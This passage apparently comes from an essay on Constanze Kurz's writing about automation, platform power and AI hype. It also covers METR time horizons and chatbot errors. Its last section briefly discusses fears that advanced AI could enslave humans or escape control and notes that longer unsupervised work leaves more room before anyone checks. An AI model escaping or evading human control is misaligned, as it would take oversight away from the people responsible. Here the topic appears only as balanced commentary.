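The book does not oppose automation. Kurz and Rieger cite a saying attributed to the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem that machines should do all the work they can so that people are free for more interesting things. They think this already happens where social conditions are right. The introduction proposes no specific measure, such as a tax on automated production, and leaves the conditions for a fair replacement of human labour to the end of the book. The epilogue begins on page 267 of 288, so the book devotes far less space to remedies than to describing the machines.

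No hostile review of the book has turned up. Hans Hütt welcomed it in the taz in December 2013 as the futurist manifesto of the twenty-first century. Five months later, the novelist Ilija Trojanow wrote in the same paper that machines are humanity's great opportunity, provided they do not belong to a few individuals. His conclusion is more definite than the one in the book's introduction.

Butollo is more concerned with wages and hours than with ownership. He blames the spread of insecure work on political decisions and weak unions more than on technology, and therefore thinks politics can reverse it. He wants shorter working hours at full pay, and better pay in care, logistics and simple services, which the profits of highly productive industries could help fund. He opposes an unconditional basic income because employers could then keep workers on call for very little pay, knowing the state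 covers the minimum.

Butollo's objection depends on how high the income is. People who can live on it can turn down a bad job, so employers would have to offer more. If it covers only half the rent, he is probably right. A tax on automated production would be hard to assess, as his example of the banks shows. A tax office can count robots, but it would have trouble deciding how many clerks an online form has replaced.

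Owning a machine does not always mean controlling it. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker John Deere, alleging that farmers who had bought its tractors had to rely on its authorised dealers for many repairs because only the dealers had the full repair software. Kurz and Rieger's book begins its account of bread production with farm machines like these.

### The "creepy line"

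Four years after *Arbeitsfrei*, Kurz and Rieger contributed an essay to the volume Augstein edited. The essay's title translates as "Autonomy and the capacity to act in the digital world: crossing the 'creepy line'?", and it opens the book's section on the power of digital companies. The phrase "creepy line" comes from Eric Schmidt, who said in 2010, as head of Google, that the company's policy was to go right up to the line without crossing it, which leaves Google to decide where the line is.

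The title also pairs autonomy with the capacity to act, and a person can have autonomy without much capacity to act. For example, a parent may decide against a messaging service for good reasons but still have to install it because the other parents in the class arrange everything there.

In the next essay in the volume, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov sets out how he thinks such dependence arises. In Augstein's summary, technology companies subsidise everyday life with free or very cheap services and collect data in return. Their investors accept losses in the billions because they hope for a dominant position later. Public bodies become dependent too. A city that cannot afford its buses has good reason to let in the ride-hailing company Uber, and governments that rely on such services can hardly risk a fight with the companies.

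Morozov's account is plausible, though it leaves out how much people gain from the services. The difficulty of leaving a service is a better test of whether people have lost their freedom than its low price, which is not proof on its own. Changing a search engine takes a minute, but a city that has closed its bus routes and sold the buses may need years to replace Uber.

Critics of the FAZ's campaign against Google doubted that such distinctions had much place in it. Weiß wrote in May 2014 that the paper was now publishing in English because it wanted the EU to regulate Google, and could no longer expect only the applause it was used to from other German culture sections. Benjamin Bratton, the theorist he quoted, accused Zuboff's article of ignorance and "sloppy and fearful analogies". But Bratton also saw "literally a million reasons" for a fierce debate about Google's geopolitical power,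 and complained that articles like Zuboff's lowered the quality of that debate. No reply from Kurz to either critic has turned up.

Augstein recalls two of Schirrmacher's ideas for giving users back some control. Europe could build its own networks, a project Schirrmacher likened to the moon landing, or, more cheaply, force American companies to obey European law, with fines of perhaps 2 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Augstein complains that politicians had capitulated and nothing had happened. This was too gloomy even in 2017, since the EU had adopted the GDPR the year before, with fines of up to 4 per cent.

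Fines punish a company for misusing data, but they do not make it easier for users to leave. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 does more to help them leave. It requires the largest platforms to let users take their data elsewhere, and the largest messaging services to connect with smaller rivals on request. A parent could then use a smaller messenger and still reach the rest of the class, if that messenger has requested the connection.

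## AI hype and generative AI, before and after 2019

In *Arbeitsfrei*, Kurz and Rieger expected many small programs, each "dumber" than a person, to take over mental work. In February 2019, during the column's last year, the American company OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model. Such a program has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. GPT-2 was new in that a single model could do so many different things. According to *OpenAI*, a Science Media Center briefing for journalists, the company said that GPT-2 could write coherent texts, translate, answer questions and clearly beat earlier models at reading comprehension.

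A language model writes text one short piece at a time, often a word or part of a word. It calculates how probable each possible next piece is, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. ChatGPT works the same way, but it was trained further using people's ratings of its answers. This process has no step for checking whether a sentence is true, although newer systems can also search the web or run calculations.

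OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, citing "concerns about malicious applications", and journalists soon wrote headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. The American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought the headlines were overwrought, but the program impressed her. She found it far superior to Stu-Bot, an older text generator she remembered. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The alarm was premature for GPT-2, and it also brought the young company a great deal of publicity.

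### Kurz before and after ChatGPT

No instalments of the column have turned up on GPT-2, chatbots, faked video, AI as a sales term, or AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Kurz's biography on Elevate's site lists her subjects as data security, privacy, election computers and technology's effects on society, and does not mention AI.

*Arbeitsfrei* suggests that Kurz took AI's potential seriously in those years. Its forecast for mental work was a bold claim about what software would be able to do, and Kurz and Rieger's doubts were about who would gain from it.

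Kurz's clearest statement on generative AI is *Maschinelles Lernen*, a 2023 article for netzpolitik.org that she wrote with Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist and one of her co-authors on the *Gewissensbits* series. They called machine learning "not as brilliant as some hoped" (Weber-Wulff and Kurz, 2023). According to the introduction, the two were venting their frustration that the discussion about ChatGPT would not die down, but they also had three simple rules for using AI ethically, so they presumably considered some uses acceptable.

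The picture above the article shows a machine-generated parrot that, according to the caption, at least resembles a real one. It probably alludes to "stochastic parrots", a term the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors coined in 2021 for language models that string words together without understanding them.

"Not as brilliant as some hoped" is hard to test because it doesn't specify a task or whose hopes it means. It is certainly true of anyone who expected ChatGPT to replace every lawyer within a year. The phrase is a judgement about expectations in 2023, so the performance of later models cannot refute it.

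Kurz's other writing that year was mostly about the state. The contents list of *Mensch* (2023), the June issue of the computer professionals' journal FIfF-Kommunikation, includes an article by Kurz on setting limits to the intelligence services and another, with Markus Reuter, whose title means "Listening, but not hacking". A third title, which translates as "What law enforcement will soon have to deal with", is listed near several pieces on ChatGPT, so the article may be about language models.

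By 2026 the AI in question was mainly surveillance technology, as in Kurz's October talk on cameras that scan for conspicuous behaviour. In *Polizeigesetz* (2026), published two months earlier, the Chaos Computer Club criticised the Thuringian government's plan to give its police face recognition, behaviour scanners and automated data analysis. Nothing shows that Kurz wrote the text.

No statement by Kurz about generative AI has turned up on two other subjects, training data and dependence on a few suppliers. Other articles on netzpolitik.org's *Schlagwort* page for AI addressed them in 2023. One reported that the video service Zoom had used a clause deep in its terms of use to give itself permission to train AI on customers' data. Another criticised OpenAI for concealing how it had made GPT-4, a successor to GPT-2, for fear of competitors. In an interview, the researcher Milagros Miceli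 described the people who prepare training data for a few dollars.

### What the systems can do

In 2019, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung printed some firm statements about the limits of machines. Giersberg concluded that robots were no match for human intelligence, relying partly on Chris Boos, the owner of a Frankfurt software company. In the newspaper's collection, Boos argues that AI copies only the part of human intelligence that runs on electrical signals, while a large part depends on chemical processes that nobody has fully researched, let alone reproduced.

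Even if Boos is right about the brain, it does not follow that AI is "no match for human intelligence". A program can do a job without copying the way people do it, just as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings, so the useful test is whether it gets the job done. In July 2025 an AI model from Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, earning a gold-medal score. The claim is therefore out of date for problems like these.

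METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures how much work a model can do by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025, METR reported that the best models had a time horizon of about an hour on mostly software tasks, and that this had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years.

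Most employers need more than half of their tasks completed, though. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 24 hours and, as a rough simplification, is equally likely to go wrong in each hour of work. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5 to the power of *t*/24. For an eight-hour task this gives 79 per cent, so the model would fail at about one in five tasks that fill a working day. An employer who needs 99 per cent could only give it tasks that take a person up to about 21 minutes. How much this matters depends on whether anyone notices the failures.

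Suppose a chatbot answers 97 per cent of easy questions correctly and its errors are random. If five people ask it the same easy question, all five will get the right answer in only about 86 per cent of cases.

For a public office, this would mean that two people with the same problem sometimes get different advice. An office that answered 10,000 enquiries a month with 97 per cent accuracy would send out 300 wrong answers. Human clerks make mistakes too, so the office would need to know its clerks' error rate before it could conclude that this was worse.

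### What sellers promise

IBM's Watson is a good example of a sales promise that failed during the column's years. Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM went on to promote it for medicine, although winning a quiz was very little evidence that it could help treat cancer. An audit by the University of Texas System later found that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had spent more than 62 million dollars on a Watson project for cancer treatment. The center put the project on hold without having used the system on patients.

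But sellers do not always exaggerate, and a company that fears regulation has good reason to make its product sound harmless. Boos was selling AI when he played down its prospects. In the same article, a manager at Microsoft described AI as a supplement to human intelligence for dangerous and laborious tasks. Germany's digital industry association wrote that AI follows human patterns of thought because people program it. This is reassuring but misleading, since a neural network learns its patterns from data, often in a form its makers cannot explain.

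The American researcher Eric Topol, whose survey Müller-Jung discussed in the FAZ, described programs that read X-ray images 150 times faster than experienced radiologists and at least as reliably. Yet hospital patients still saw only doctors. Topol thought medicine would get no further than "level 3", a term from self-driving cars, at which the machine works alone but can call on a human to take over. One exception already existed, a program the US Food and Drug Administration had approved in 2018 to screen diabetics for eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image.

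Whether a promise sounds like hype is a poor guide to whether it will come true. In early 2023, a prediction that a language model would reach a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad within three years would have sounded like hype, but it was correct. It is more useful to ask what the seller has tested. In its 2024 case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's.

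In a 2023 study, Weber-Wulff and her colleagues tested 14 programs meant to recognise AI-written text. None reached 80 per cent accuracy, and most errors were AI text mistaken for human work. A university that used one of these programs would have missed many cheats and could still have accused honest students. Both the detectors and the text generators have changed since then.

Surveillance products need the same treatment. The abstract of Khaos im Kiez's *Resisting Surveillance AI* (2026), a talk at an event of the Berlin CCC, describes two studies by the doctoral researcher A. Pranav and colleagues. Pranav rebuilt AI surveillance systems like those German authorities are introducing and found that they were highly error-prone and produced nonsensical results. The training data included recordings made on college campuses and in marketplaces without people's consent. The second study, on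 "AI-washing", or misleading claims about AI in marketing, found that a fifth of German start-ups were working on "surveillance and deception". Pranav adds that the state is outsourcing surveillance to such companies without auditing them enough.

The talk ends with a call to resist these systems, so Pranav is hardly neutral. The replication is stronger evidence because a manufacturer who disagrees can repeat it. The figure of one fifth is less informative because it combines start-ups that watch people with those that mislead them.

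### Who pays for the mistakes

A seller can keep a promise of fewer mistakes and still leave some people worse off. At the conference on AI in the welfare state that the FAZ covered, the computer scientist Edward Felten explained that developers usually try to reduce the total number of errors, and that the easiest way to do that may be to have all the errors affect one group.

Suppose a welfare office handles 9,000 applications from citizens and 1,000 from recent immigrants. A program that gets 2 per cent of each group's applications wrong makes 200 mistakes. A second program makes only 190, but it gets 1 per cent of the citizens' applications wrong and 10 per cent of the immigrants'. An office that looks only at the total will buy the second program, and immigrants' applications will be ten times as likely as citizens' to be handled wrongly.

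Felten himself thought that better algorithms could always reduce such problems. Cary Coglianese, a lawyer at the same conference, said that in the United States skin colour largely determined who received higher disability benefits, under a system run entirely by people. Software, he said, could expose such inequalities. Beck reports that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors make a similar argument. They say that a program's data and results can be stored, and that testers can feed it invented cases to see how it treats them.

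Chatbots have an advantage over human officials because they are easier to test for prejudice. An auditor can submit the same application to a chatbot a thousand times under a German and a Turkish name, which would be impractical with an official. Chatbots give varying answers, so the auditor would need many repetitions to tell prejudice from chance. The office would also have to give the auditor access.

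With generative AI, mistakes can now also harm people who never used the system. In 2024 a journalist from Tübingen discovered that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot was presenting him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered as a court reporter. The mistake probably arose because his name had often appeared near descriptions of such crimes. No customer had chosen a threshold or drawn up a list of suspicious behaviour, and the journalist had no contract with Microsoft under which to complain.

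Customers have an easier time. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a man about discounted fares for bereaved relatives, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal held the operator responsible, which is the same solution as for software that scores people, and it needed no special law on AI to do so.

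### Present harms and future risks

Many AI researchers think that focusing on wrong answers and intrusive cameras misses the greater danger. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. An article in the German political monthly Blätter stressed that the warning came from AI experts and not, as one might have expected, from humanities departments. One danger it discussed was that AI might enslave humans. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, considered this possible, and OpenAI did not rule it out either.

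The reaction on netzpolitik.org was scornful. One commentary called the letter "bullshit" in several respects, and another called the whole AI hype a deception staged to make money. A third article argued that the myth of an overpowering AI served to promote commercial surveillance, prevent regulation and conceal the exploitation of workers. Kurz writes for the site, but nothing connects her with these three pieces. No statement by her on the risks of far more capable AI has turned up.

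The commentators had some reason to suspect the motives behind the warnings. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company less than four months later. But Hinton left his job at Google that spring to speak freely, and a pause would have cost the leading companies money. Even if the warnings were self-serving, they could still be correct.

Boos had given the FAZ a more cheerful reason not to worry, which was that a robot cleverer than people would soon notice that conditions for it were better away from Earth. That may be true, but the robot would first have to build its rockets on Earth.

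Progress since 2023 has weakened the argument that AI is too feeble to be dangerous. METR's results show that people can hand over longer and longer tasks to AI, and the longer a program works alone, the more it can do before anyone checks. The results do not show that a system would escape human control or want to. Concern about this need not mean neglecting the people AI already harms. The EU's AI Act regulates systems that assess welfare claims and also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

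The complaint about OpenAI's secrecy over GPT-4 is relevant to both concerns. If researchers do not know what data a company used or how it trained a model, they will find it harder to discover why the model treats immigrants worse and to judge what it might do when it works unsupervised for a week.
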